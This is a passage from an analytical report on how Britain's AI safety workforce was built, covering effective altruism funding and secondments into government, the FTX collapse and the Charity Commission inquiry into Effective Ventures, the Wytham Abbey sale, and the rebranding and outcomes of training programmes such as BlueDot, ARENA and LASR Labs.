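Some people tied to this work were already in government before any of the three organisations could send them there. Dannreuther co-founded HIPE, a grassroots network in government, while she was a civil servant. Such a network can affect careers without recruiting anyone new. Officials change posts often, and one who hears from colleagues about a vacancy on a biosecurity or technology team may apply for it instead of a transport job. The move would leave little public trace because the official would still work for the civil service.

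Staff on secondment work temporarily for another organisation and then normally return. In 2025 GovAI seconded more staff, part time or full time, to places including the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy and for AISI. Secondees learn how the department makes decisions. The department gains specialists without a long recruitment process, and officials can see how they work before a permanent post comes up.

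The creation of the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 gave people with this background a government employer devoted to advanced AI. The strongest evidence that the route leads there is GovAI's reports of fellows and scholars joining AISI. Those reports date from 2025, two years after the institute was founded, so they provide little evidence about who built the Taskforce. Leung's career shows more of the route, since she co-wrote the CLTR report *Future Proof* in 2021 and later took a senior post at AISI, but her co-authorship does not establish that CLTR helped her get that post.

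AISI also recruits well beyond these organisations. Its director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that its experts come from around the world and have direct experience of the frontiers of AI.

That description fits engineers and researchers from AI companies at least as well as graduates of a policy fellowship. An institute that tests models needs people who can build and break them, and none of the three organisations mainly teaches those skills. Their former staff are better suited to deciding which dangers to test for and explaining the results to ministers.

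### The 2023 dispute over influence

In November 2023 the British government held the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Some critics thought the ideas behind it had come from a small, well-funded movement. *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI*, published in the online magazine spiked that December, made the charge bluntly. It claimed that politicians had become actors in a drama written by followers of fringe beliefs, and concluded: "The weirdos have captured Westminster."

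The article used the label TESCREAL, which the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the researcher Timnit Gebru coined for seven overlapping sets of beliefs about technology and the future. They include effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people. The label is a poor guide to what individuals believe, since someone can worry about AI accidents without being a transhumanist, and working at a think tank doesn't prove that someone holds any of the seven sets of beliefs.

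spiked based its case largely on money. It argued that these subcultures would have languished in obscurity without rich donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, whose money had bought respectability. The first part of this is plausible. The parliamentary group shrank when it could not raise enough, and CLTR and GovAI could not have grown as they did without large grants.

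It is harder to show that the money determined what the organisations told the government. CLTR describes itself as independent and non-partisan. It lists some effective altruist ideas among its inspirations, chiefly the search for important, neglected and tractable problems, alongside academic research, risk management in business and concern for social justice. This is a general description, not a direct reply to spiked's accusation. The parliamentary group says that its members and secretariat set its agenda, and that it seeks funders who want to support that agenda.

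The group's history supports that statement, since its funders did not stop it from turning to Ukraine and defence when its staff changed. CLTR's case is less clear, because its AI and biosecurity units match the two programmes under which Open Philanthropy made its grant. Open Philanthropy may have chosen an organisation that already shared its priorities, or CLTR may have neglected nuclear war and climate change because nobody offered to pay for that work. Either way, the funder affected which subjects had well-staffed advocates in Whitehall, even if it never asked for a particular recommendation.

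That is a real form of influence, but "capture" implies that ministers stopped making up their own minds. They had other reasons to be interested in AI in 2023. ChatGPT had made the technology famous a few months earlier, and hosting a summit gave Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, a chance to lead on an international issue. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works, gave Sunak credit for attempting this. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill also reported complaints about the summit's narrow list of participants and its doom-laden focus. Those complaints are easier to defend than spiked's, because a guest list can leave out people with relevant knowledge whether or not a movement has captured the host.

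These organisations also kept their access to government after Sunak left office. CLTR had briefed Labour, and in November 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Leung both spoke at a GovAI event on the two years since Bletchley. Officials from different governments may have found the organisations' advice useful, though a critic could equally take this access as proof of how well connected they are. Secondments deserve closer attention than speeches, because a secondee may help to write policy from inside a department. The public could better judge the risk if departments published what each secondee works on and who pays them.

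Hilton complains that policy organisations, including those in effective altruism, often count meetings and press mentions as impact when these are only evidence of work. Critics who treat a meeting or a grant as proof of influence make the same mistake. Hilton instead estimates how large a policy change was, how much of it his group caused and how likely it was to have happened anyway.

The group's strongest claim under this method concerns a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk management, which the Lords agreed in April 2020 to set up. The group's staff had worked on the proposal with Lord Rees (the Astronomer Royal) and 16 other members, and they knew of nobody else asking for such an inquiry. In March 2021 the government promised to review how it assesses risks. By the end of 2025, Hilton could find only "incremental, although not transformative" changes to how Britain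 identifies and manages extreme risks, though he thought there might be others that weren't public.

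## The FTX collapse, Wytham Abbey and the Charity Commission inquiry

Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's richest donors, founded FTX, an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the movement lost his funding, and the Charity Commission began to investigate Effective Ventures (EV), the charity that housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. In April 2022, EV had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, which it later sold at a heavy loss. EV says that FTX did not pay for the house, and the Commission's inquiry report does not mention it.

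### Bankman-Fried as an example to readers

80,000 Hours had held Bankman-Fried up as a positive example of earning to give. It told his story on its website and interviewed him on its podcast. He seemed to have followed, on a huge scale, its 2011 advice to become an ethical banker.

On 11 November 2022, FTX and connected companies filed for bankruptcy after customers rushed to withdraw money that FTX could not pay. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of seven charges of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 he was sentenced to 25 years in prison and ordered to forfeit $11 billion, as the charity news site Civil Society reported in *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale* (2024).

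80,000 Hours removed most references to Sam Bankman-Fried from its website. It kept the original story about him and the podcast page as a public record, and added notes about the collapse to the podcast page. It said it deeply regretted featuring him so prominently, and changed how it vets people for such stories. In February 2023 its interim chief executive, Brenton Mayer, wrote that he had found the news reports "jarring and disorienting".

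The case exposed a weakness in the replaceability argument for earning to give, which assumes that the donor would do the job in much the same way as whoever would otherwise have had it. If the donor commits a fraud that the other person would not have committed, the customers' losses must also be counted, and they can easily exceed the donations. 80,000 Hours did use the word "ethical" in 2011, but the argument included no way to weigh this kind of harm.

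The second edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide, released in 2023, puts more weight on avoiding harm and discusses Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale. By then earning to give was a small part of the organisation's advice, so his disgrace did little to weaken its case for working on AI safety. People considering those careers had more reason to worry about lost funding and about whether to trust an organisation that had recommended him.

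### How much FTX money the charities returned

FTX and its foundation had given money to EV and its American sister charity. Each charity agreed to repay the FTX bankruptcy estate, which collects money for the people and companies FTX owes. The Charity Commission puts the repayment at $4,246,503, while Zachary Robinson's *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023), written when he was interim head of the American charity, gives $26,786,503.

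Both figures are correct, because the Commission regulates only the British charity, while Robinson was adding the British and American charities together. The difference is $22,540,000, which matches the $22.54 million that EA Forum commenters found in court papers about the American charity, in a thread started by the user Habryka.

The Commission also reports that EV held £3.3 million and a separate $300,000 from FTX when it raised the alarm in November 2022. At $1.20 to the pound, these total about $4.26 million, so they appear to be the money EV later returned. EV's accounts record the repayment as £3,340,021.

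Robinson wrote that the charities had repaid everything they received from FTX in 2022. According to the commenters, the American charity had received about $2.7 million more in 2018 and 2019, and the estate gave up its claim to that money in return for all of the 2022 money. One commenter thought the estate would probably have lost a case over the 2018 payments because they were made more than four years before the bankruptcy.

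FTX's gifts were a small part of the British charity's money. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024) reports that EV's income tripled to £55.7 million in the year to June 2022. The £3.34 million it returned was equal to about 6% of that, and some of it may have arrived after June. The American charity received more than five times as much from FTX in 2022. Most of that was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, according to a commenter who cited the court papers.

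Robinson said that the repayments would not use new donations, and that every original donor whose money went towards them had agreed. He did not name the donors, but Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had covered the American share. The settlements therefore spared the projects a sudden bill, though they could not replace the grants the projects had hoped to receive from FTX in later years.

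### What the Charity Commission found

EV's trustees reported the collapse to the Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Two of them had ties to FTX, one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund, which made charitable grants. By 2 December the other trustees had excluded both from decisions about the bankruptcy.

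The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December 2022 and published its report on 22 May 2024. The inquiry examined whether the charity's assets were at risk and whether the trustees were protecting them. It also looked at how the trustees governed the charity, including their relations with funders and their handling of conflicts of interest.

The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" in handling the assets. They had set the FTX money aside without spending it, and had obtained a defence against money laundering from the National Crime Agency. A charity needs this defence when it suspects that money it holds may come from crime, because handling the money could otherwise be an offence. The Commission took no part in the settlement negotiations.

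The inquiry's findings about the years before the collapse were less favourable. EV had rules on conflicts of interest but gave trustees and staff no formal training in recognising or reporting them. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. In its press release, the Charity Commission (2024) said it was not always clear whether the two trustees were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation. It found no evidence that they had acted improperly or that anyone had mismanaged a conflict.

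EV had financial procedures too, but staff did not always follow them, and the charity did not review them regularly as its income grew. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022, when its income reached £55.7 million. The Commission regarded this as a weakness that EV had since corrected.

In February 2023 the trustees made a second report, about a safeguarding incident that happened before the person involved joined the board. They investigated and found no wider pattern within the charity. The person resigned, and the Commission advised EV on how to strengthen its safeguarding policies further. The only regulatory actions the Commission lists are demands for information and formal advice of this kind.

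Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That description is fair to the trustees but omits most of the report's criticism. When EV announced the result in *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (2024), one reader replied that it was frustrating to find basic controls missing at a core organisation of a movement that criticises other charities for being ineffective. Another reply gave a more balanced summary of the report: EV had fallen below the expected standard in several areas, then corrected this to the Commission's satisfaction.

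The inquiry did not set out to establish whether anyone in the movement should have doubted Bankman-Fried earlier. EV commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and by September 2023 it had found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud. EV did not publish the details, citing confidences and legal privilege, so outsiders have to take its summary on trust. The finding also does not rule out that people at EV ignored warning signs, and Robinson acknowledged that knowledge of the crime was not the only concern.

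EV now keeps a register of conflicts and asks trustees to declare any at the start of each board meeting. But according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), one of the three current trustees, Eli Rose, works for Open Philanthropy and has significant influence over some of its grants to the charity's projects. Open Philanthropy provided £7.1 million of EV's £12.1 million income that year, or 59%. Declaring the tie prevents the confusion over roles that the Commission criticised, but does not reduce the charity's dependence on Open Philanthropy. The trustees list the loss of major donors among their main risks.

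### The purchase and sale of Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey is a Grade I-listed manor house near Oxford with 25 acres of gardens and parkland. The estate agent Savills put it on the market for £15 million in 2021, according to Civil Society's *£15m Oxford property purchase not funded by failed crypto platform says charity*. EV bought it on 1 April 2022 to host workshops and conferences, and told Civil Society that no money had come from FTX or anyone affiliated with it.

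The money came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended two grants. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, later put their total at £17,324,697. The venue followed the model of conference houses that the Rockefeller and Brocher foundations already supported. Open Philanthropy classed the grants as support for the community working to reduce global catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI.

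One argument for buying a venue rather than renting one is that a charity can sell it if the plan fails and recover much of the price, provided the building keeps its value. Open Philanthropy allowed for a sale. If the house proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, EV would sell it and spend the proceeds on its own operations.

The project held about 20 workshops and conferences in the year to June 2024. In that year EV spent £964,251 from the fund reserved for the house, or about £48,000 per event, not counting the fall in the building's value. The events may still have been worth the money, because a single good workshop can start a research project worth far more. But in spring 2024 the project's managing director, Elizabeth Garrett, announced that it had not met its major funders' bar for funding and that the board would sell the house.

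EV first tried to sell the house for what it had paid. Property advisers then told the trustees the market had weakened since 2022 and advised them to cut the price sharply. The sale went through in November 2025. EV's accounts give the price as £6 million, and Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives it as £5.95 million, so the figure in the accounts is probably rounded up.

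The grant exceeded the sale price by more than £11 million, but it also covered renovation and running costs, which the charity would not expect to recover from a buyer. The accounts allow a better estimate of the loss. They show the cost of all EV's freehold property, and subtracting that of another property sold that year leaves the cost of Wytham Abbey alone.

| Wytham Abbey in the accounts, June 2025 | Amount |
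|---|---|
| Recorded cost | £15,046,455 |
| Depreciation so far | −£452,656 |
| Write-down to the expected sale price | −£8,593,799 |
| Remaining value | £6,000,000 |

EV therefore sold the house for about £9 million (60%) less than its recorded cost, which may include fees and some building work as well as the purchase price. The official write-down is slightly smaller because EV had already charged some depreciation. The remaining £2.3 million or so of the grant was available for other renovation and running costs.

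This is a large sum for the field, more than twice the £4 million that Open Philanthropy granted CLTR over three years. The same money could have paid for a substantial amount of policy work or training, though the comparison doesn't show that CLTR received less because of the house, since Open Philanthropy funded both.

EV at first promised that the proceeds, after selling costs, would go to high-impact charities. On 3 May 2024 it amended *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* (2024) to say that some of the money would pay for EV's own general costs, and that the writer considered EV a high-impact charity. This use of the money was consistent with the original terms of the grant, but anyone who had read only the first version could reasonably have felt misled.

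The house also became linked to the FTX story. Civil Society's headlines about the sale call EV a "crypto-backed charity", although the articles explain that the purchase money came from elsewhere. A student who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that EV had bought the house with FTX customers' stolen deposits.

### The break-up of Effective Ventures

In November 2023 EV's trustees decided that all its projects should become independent. A shared charity makes it easier to start a project, because the founders don't have to register their own organisation or hire lawyers and accountants. But the projects share trustees, legal risks and a reputation. Robinson wrote that the events of 2022 had made these drawbacks much more obvious, and that separate organisations would make the movement more resilient.

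The break-up affected much of the route into AI safety because GovAI and BlueDot Impact, which runs the courses that began in Cambridge, were also EV projects. The dates below come from EV's accounts, including its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024).

| Project | Left EV | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 1 February 2024 | Advice to large donors |
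| BlueDot Impact | 29 February 2024 | Courses on AI safety and other problems |
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 | Donation pledges |
| GovAI | 15 November 2024 | AI policy research and fellowships |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 | Research on the transition to superintelligent AI |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 | Career advice and placement |
| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 | Online fellowship for teenagers |
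| Centre for Effective Altruism, with EA Funds | Still inside in February 2026 | Conferences, groups and grants |

80,000 Hours says it became independent of EV on 1 April 2025. It expected the separation to make it legally, financially and reputationally independent, and so less likely to be harmed by a scandal at another project.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has taken longest to leave EV. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025), it said it hoped to leave together with EA Funds on 1 July 2025. The two merged on that date but stayed inside EV, and in *Building sustainable momentum* the Centre postponed its departure to early or mid-2026. EV had planned to close "in 2025 or beyond", but in its latest accounts, which its trustees signed in January 2026, it gives the date as "in 2026 or beyond".

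Independence required the Centre to take over work such as finance, law and personnel, and its operations team grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025. Smaller projects may struggle to pay for this kind of support. The Centre argued that EA Funds, which had only two full-time employees, was more likely to survive inside a larger organisation.

This merger also works against the aim of spreading power more widely. The Centre admitted that projects competing with it might now find it harder to get grants from EA Funds, but it decided that stability was worth this risk and promised to welcome other funders. The break-up has separated the organisations that might train or advise members of a new British AI safety group, but it has created few new sources of funding for such a group.

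### 80,000 Hours without a permanent head

Howie Lempel, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, left to run EV during the emergency that followed the collapse, and Mayer stood in for him. In October 2023 Lempel decided not to return, and in January 2024 Niel Bowerman took over permanently. 80,000 Hours says that the long wait created uncertainty and made it harder to make ambitious plans.

It therefore had no permanent leader throughout 2023, the year of the Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit. This may have delayed the decision to concentrate on AGI, because the organisation says it has been stable enough to develop its strategy only since Bowerman's appointment. The gap did less damage to its everyday services, and it held 1,507 advising calls in 2023, more than in 2022 or 2024.

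### Whether the scandal put people off AI safety

Applications for 80,000 Hours' advising rose by 40% in 2023 and by another 19% in 2024, which suggests that the scandal did not drive away large numbers of people. GovAI, which was still part of EV, received roughly 300 applications for its winter fellowship in 2024 and more than 1,500 for the one in 2025.

These figures rule out a general collapse of interest, but they don't show that FTX had no effect. ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the bankruptcy and brought many new people to the subject, and 80,000 Hours was spending heavily on advertising. Without the scandal, applications might have risen even faster. The scandal may also have put off some experienced professionals with reputations to protect, whose absence would barely change the number of applications.

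The Centre for Effective Altruism is a useful comparison because its programmes promote the movement as a whole. Participation in them fell moderately over 2023 and 2024, while interest in AI careers was growing. This fits the idea that FTX harmed the movement more than it harmed AI safety. But the Centre describes 2025 as its first concerted effort since FTX to grow the movement, so some of the fall may reflect a lack of recruiting. Participation rose by 20–25% in 2025, and the EA Global conference in London that year was the largest ever, with 1,596 people.

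The effect on grants is less clear. EV reported in its 2024 accounts that all the projects affected by the bankruptcy had either found other funding or "adjusted their plans". This could mean cancelling a course or leaving a job unfilled, and the accounts do not list the projects that did so. The British charity received only a small share of the FTX money that the two charities returned, but that share does not measure how much FTX had promised to other groups or to individual researchers in Britain.

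Oxford has also lost research posts since FTX failed. The Future of Humanity Institute has closed, and so has the Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good. Both had shared EV's Oxford offices. EV's accounts do not connect either closure with FTX, so attributing them to the scandal would require other evidence.

Claims about trust rest mainly on opinion and anecdote. The Centre says that damage to the movement's reputation makes some people nervous about applying for its communications jobs. It describes one candidate who was reluctant to have effective altruism on her CV until a humorous Forum post changed her mind. By contrast, a Rethink Priorities survey in early 2025 found that people who had heard of the movement mostly viewed it favourably, and about as favourably as a year earlier. But the survey cannot show how a Whitehall employer would react to seeing effective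 altruism on an application.

The figures for advising and for the Centre's programmes are also worldwide. A closer test for Britain would compare student group membership before and after November 2022 and track British researchers whose FTX grants never arrived. It would also have to include AI safety programmes that had dropped the effective altruism name or never used it, because a student who avoided the movement after FTX could still have joined one.

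## The move from effective altruism branding to AI safety branding

A British student worried about AI in 2020 would probably have looked for others who shared that concern in an effective altruism group. By 2026, such a student could take a free online course on AI safety and then apply for a paid research fellowship in London without ever discussing effective altruism's other causes, such as malaria prevention. But several of the people who built this newer route came from effective altruism, and Coefficient Giving still provides much of its funding.

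### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact, which took over the Cambridge AI safety course in 2022, is now a common place to begin an AI safety career. One of its three founders, Dewi Erwan, had been executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge, according to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). Another, Jamie Bernardi, had left a technology company to do independent research on AI. He writes in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's* that he had spent four years reaching the forefront of the field and saw that newcomers needed a faster way in. The third, Will Saunter, had been at the same Cambridge college as Bernardi.

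In its launch announcement, BlueDot Impact said its founders had set up a new organisation because they wanted to work solely on the courses. They had been running one on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and another on alternative proteins, which replace meat from farmed animals. The new name therefore had to suit more than one cause, and it referred to neither AI nor effective altruism. BlueDot later narrowed its range, and by February 2026 it had courses on AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity (Landes, 2026, *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*), but none on proteins.

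BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 for 2023 and 3,500 for 2024. If these are annual figures, about half of the 10,000 or more people it has trained took a course in 2025 or 2026, after it began running courses every month. When BlueDot published *Startup studio*, it had five staff and had raised $34 million. The total is now $71 million, and it plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. It has also awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects. BlueDot names no donors alongside these totals, so they do not show whether it has found money outside the movement's usual funders.

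Most people who take a course do not end up in the field. According to BlueDot Impact, Erwan put the number of people working full time on making AI go well at two to three thousand in October 2026. Even if all of them had taken a BlueDot course, some 7,000 of its participants would be doing something else. When it had trained 7,000 people, BlueDot Impact said in a profile on a jobs site that hundreds of its graduates worked at Anthropic, DeepMind and AISI. If "hundreds" means between 200 and 500, that is 3% to 7% of those trained, a respectable share for a free online course. But some of those graduates may have had their jobs, or been on their way to them, before they enrolled.

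BlueDot was legally part of Effective Ventures until February 2024, more than a year after it changed its name. During that time, it taught under its own brand while Effective Ventures' trustees were responsible for it. BlueDot's current account of its history starts with reading groups at Cambridge in 2021 and does not mention effective altruism.

BlueDot also moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, though it still has staff in London. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco in early 2027 that pays for flights, housing and food, and a five-day programme there for would-be founders, with up to $200,000 in funding. British beginners can still take the online courses, but they would have to go to California for these programmes.

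### Training after the first course

Other programmes treat an introductory course as preparation. ML4Good (2026), which scheduled a nine-day technical bootcamp in Britain for September, looked for people who had already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or events at a local university group. University groups can teach BlueDot's material themselves, because BlueDot lets anyone run its curricula largely without permission. Students can therefore use a group that deals only with AI to get the reading list that once came through an effective altruism group.

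Such groups are also open to people beyond undergraduate level. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* describes a governance fellow at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub who had worked in venture capital and at a health start-up before interrupting a doctorate at Columbia to work on AI safety.

The next step is usually full-time training. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs, and has published detailed results for its eighth round, in summer 2026. LASR Labs has small teams each write a research paper. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a fellowship that pairs each person with a mentor. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which grew out of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, is for researchers and entrepreneurs, according to *ERA*, a notice from the Cambridge data science centre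 C2D3.

| Programme | Place and length | Work | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, summer 2026 | London, five weeks (first week optional) | Coding exercises and a short final project | Food and accommodation |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | London, 13 weeks | A paper written by a team of three or four | £15,000, food and flights |
| Pivotal | London, nine weeks | Usually a paper or report of 10–20 pages | £6,000–8,000, meals, and £2,000 for accommodation, plus travel |
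| ERA, summer 2026 | Cambridge, ten weeks | Projects to reduce risks from frontier AI | Fully funded |

LASR Labs pays about £1,150 a week, from which participants pay for their own housing. Pivotal pays roughly £670 to £890 a week, or up to about £1,110 including accommodation money. Someone without savings could live in London on either for a few months, which was rarely possible for students in the unpaid reading groups of 2020.

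MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), an American programme, also takes people in London. Its autumn 2026 fellowship runs for ten weeks in London and Berkeley, and fellows can apply to stay for another six to 12 months, according to the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker, a third-party list of AI events. The extension matters more to Britain than the short programme because a year in one city is long enough to find a job there. MATS already ran its extension from London in 2025, as LASR Labs noted in an advertisement.

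ARENA, LASR Labs, Pivotal and the MATS extension have all used the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared building much like Oxford's Trajan House, which brings together people from effective altruism organisations. Newcomers eat lunch there with staff from research groups such as Apollo Research. Participants in ARENA's summer round rated being at LISA 9.4 out of 10, but complained that it had become crowded and noisy.

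#### What ARENA's results show

ARENA teaches how language models work internally, reinforcement learning, and how to test models for dangerous abilities, with a week on each. Participants program in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. In the final week, they do a small project and get career advice.

ARENA received 571 applications for summer 2026. It gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another, so it accepted 5% or 6% of applicants. The figure of 35 fits the attendance better, because eight of those 35 people could not come and 27 started. One left partway through.

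Of the 26 who finished, 12 had doctorates or were working towards them, and eight had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA says it is not an entry-level programme. It selects for technical ability and for how likely people are to work on safety, because the skills it teaches are just as useful for making AI more powerful.

Participants guessed that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five weeks on the programme, a saving of a little over a month. One said the speed mattered less than the structure and motivation, without which they might not have learned the material. The programme saves people like that much more than a month, but a survey on the last day of an enjoyable course is not a reliable way to count them.

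By the end of the programme, six people had confirmed full-time posts in AI safety, all from offers they had received before it began. Another six were being considered for jobs, and two of those openings had come about through ARENA or LISA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", but nobody had yet hired either person, so it would be fairer to call them good leads.

#### Where people from the other programmes go

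LASR Labs says that 90% of its former participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security, including at AISI, Apollo Research, the EU's AI Act office and OpenAI's team for testing dangerous capabilities. This is hard to compare with the 60% GovAI reports for its own fellows, because GovAI counts longer-term jobs in AI governance a year after the fellowship, whereas LASR Labs sets no date and seems to count any work in the field. LASR Labs also looks for people who want to join a technical team within a year, many of whom already have industry experience or are working on a doctorate.

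A published paper helps people whose earlier work was in another subject show their ability. LASR teams spend their first week learning to judge which research questions are worth asking, then spend 12 weeks working on one. In 2025, three of their papers reached the main programme of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

Pivotal says it has had 129 fellows over seven rounds, and that some of them now work at AISI, GovAI and DeepMind. About 70% of recent fellows stayed on for funded extensions of up to six months. These extensions give fellows more time to finish their research, but also mean it takes longer to find out whether the fellowship led to a job.

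### How much changed besides the names

The London programmes depend heavily on the funder that paid for the effective altruism groups. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025* records a grant of £817,200 to ARENA. In 2026, ARENA also thanked the funder under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records £230,010 for LASR Labs. MATS has a wider range of funders, as MATS Research thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as well as Coefficient Giving.

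In October 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,256,600 for Arcadia Impact, the London organisation behind LASR Labs. According to Longterm Wiki's *Arcadia Impact*, the grant was for a shared office, effective altruism groups in London, and AI safety projects including LASR Labs and Safe AI London. The recruitment notice for LASR Labs, however, does not mention effective altruism.

In some cases the connection is also personal. Ryan Kidd, who now helps to lead MATS, was a quantum physicist who changed career direction when he discovered effective altruism during his doctorate, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, works at Google DeepMind and has supervised at LASR Labs, which ties him to AI safety but not necessarily to effective altruism. ARENA advertises mainly through its own mailing list, AI safety channels and the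 80,000 Hours job board, so many of its applicants have probably already met the movement's ideas.

Unlike BlueDot, LASR Labs replaced one AI safety name with another, having previously run its programme as AI Safety Hub Labs. ERA changed its subject more than its affiliation. The Cambridge initiative it succeeded was already separate from the effective altruism group, but covered several kinds of catastrophe, while ERA advertises for people working on frontier AI.

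### Why organisers chose other names

FTX's collapse, the obvious explanation for the move, came too late to account for BlueDot's name. A member of the founding team wrote beneath the launch announcement that they had begun thinking about alternatives in summer 2021. In August and September 2022, the team discussed the name clash with another organisation called BlueDot, which works on biosecurity. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative had also chosen its name before the collapse.

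The collapse of FTX probably gave programmes a reason to distance themselves from effective altruism. In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism acknowledged that FTX and other bad press had damaged the movement's brand. It wanted members to be able to work elsewhere "without needing to hide or disguise their ideas or associations", which implies that some felt they had to. In 2025 one of the Centre's staff wrote an April Fools' post about "EA adjacency", the habit people close to the movement have of describing themselves as merely near it. The post became one of the highest-rated ever on the EA Forum, so evidently many readers recognised the habit. This is better evidence of how individuals describe themselves than of how programmes chose their names.

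ChatGPT also came too late to explain the change in branding. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, the day Hear This Idea published its interview with Erwan as a co-founder of BlueDot. The interview covered shortages of talent in the effective altruism community and advice on building it, so he was not hiding the connection even after FTX failed. ChatGPT can explain BlueDot's growth, but only loosely, because the largest early jump, from 900 people to 3,500, came in 2024, more than a year after the release. BlueDot needed staff, teaching materials and discussion leaders before it could take everyone who was interested.

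These programmes may use AI safety branding to reach people who reject effective altruism, which would fit whom they now recruit. LASR Labs has taken engineers with a decade at Google, and chemists and physicists who had never done AI safety research. Such people may worry about AI for ordinary reasons, and a course that starts by comparing charities would be a strange way to reach them. In its launch announcement, BlueDot said it wanted to help people who had useful skills but needed support to change careers. It did not say that effective altruism was putting them off. The best-supported reason for the 2022 change is that the founders wanted to concentrate on their courses, and broader recruitment is a plausible reason for keeping the names since then.

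Applicants still face some tests of belief, even without the philosophy. ARENA prefers people who are likely to work on safety, and employers look for concern about AI risk, so someone who thinks advanced AI is harmless would struggle to progress. The agenda for BlueDot's careers panel also included whether applicants were "EA-fluent enough". Newcomers may still worry about missing references to the movement at an interview, even if they no longer have to agree with it.

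BlueDot could test the recruitment explanation simply by asking new participants whether they would have applied for the same course if an effective altruism group had run it. If nearly all said yes, the name would matter much less than organisers seem to think.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps its name

In August 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism committed itself to a "principles-first" approach, under which it would promote a general way of deciding how to do good and let people apply it to different causes. It would not rename itself, break itself up or become an AI organisation. Seven months later 80,000 Hours, then part of the same charity, announced that it would concentrate on AGI.

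The two decisions are compatible, because the Centre can go on comparing problems while 80,000 Hours specialises in one. The Centre can also still help people who conclude that AI is not the best use of their careers, but those who want to work on AI have to sit through more material that seems irrelevant to them.

The Centre's growth of 20–25% in 2025 counts against the idea that the label had become unusable. Zach and Oscar reported that it had aimed for only 7.5–10% at each level of involvement, from casual readers to the most committed. Spending on comparable activities rose by only 0.4%. But part of the growth came from added activities. The Centre ran nine of its smaller "EA Summit" events, up from three, started a four-day online career course and took over an opportunities board that would otherwise have closed. The growth figures measure use of the Centre's programmes, and the number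 of people willing to call themselves effective altruists could have grown more slowly.

In 2024 participation in the Centre's programmes fell while BlueDot's numbers apparently almost quadrupled. This is weak evidence that AI safety branding attracted more people, because the Centre had deliberately put growth aside that year and cut its spending by 24%, while BlueDot was expanding and teaching a subject that was constantly in the news. The comparison would be fairer from 2025, when both were trying to grow, but BlueDot gives no separate figure for that year.

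The Centre has found it harder to repair its reputation than to fill its events. It started 2025 with one full-time communications employee, aimed to have seven by December and ended with three, after five hires and three departures. For 2026 it set a lower target of 10–15% growth to prepare for faster growth from 2027. It was also preparing for a Netflix series about FTX, which could introduce the scandal to people too young to remember it.

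### Looking for a first job in 2026

More training has not produced a matching number of junior jobs. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About four (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. ARENA alone had just turned away more than 500 applicants.

The count is small, anonymous and not limited to Britain. A post counted as open to beginners only if its title included a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if its description set a minimum of two years' experience or less. About 33 posts fell in neither group, and a strong beginner might get some of them. But only 11 of the 69 advertisements gave a minimum number of years, and the median among those was four.

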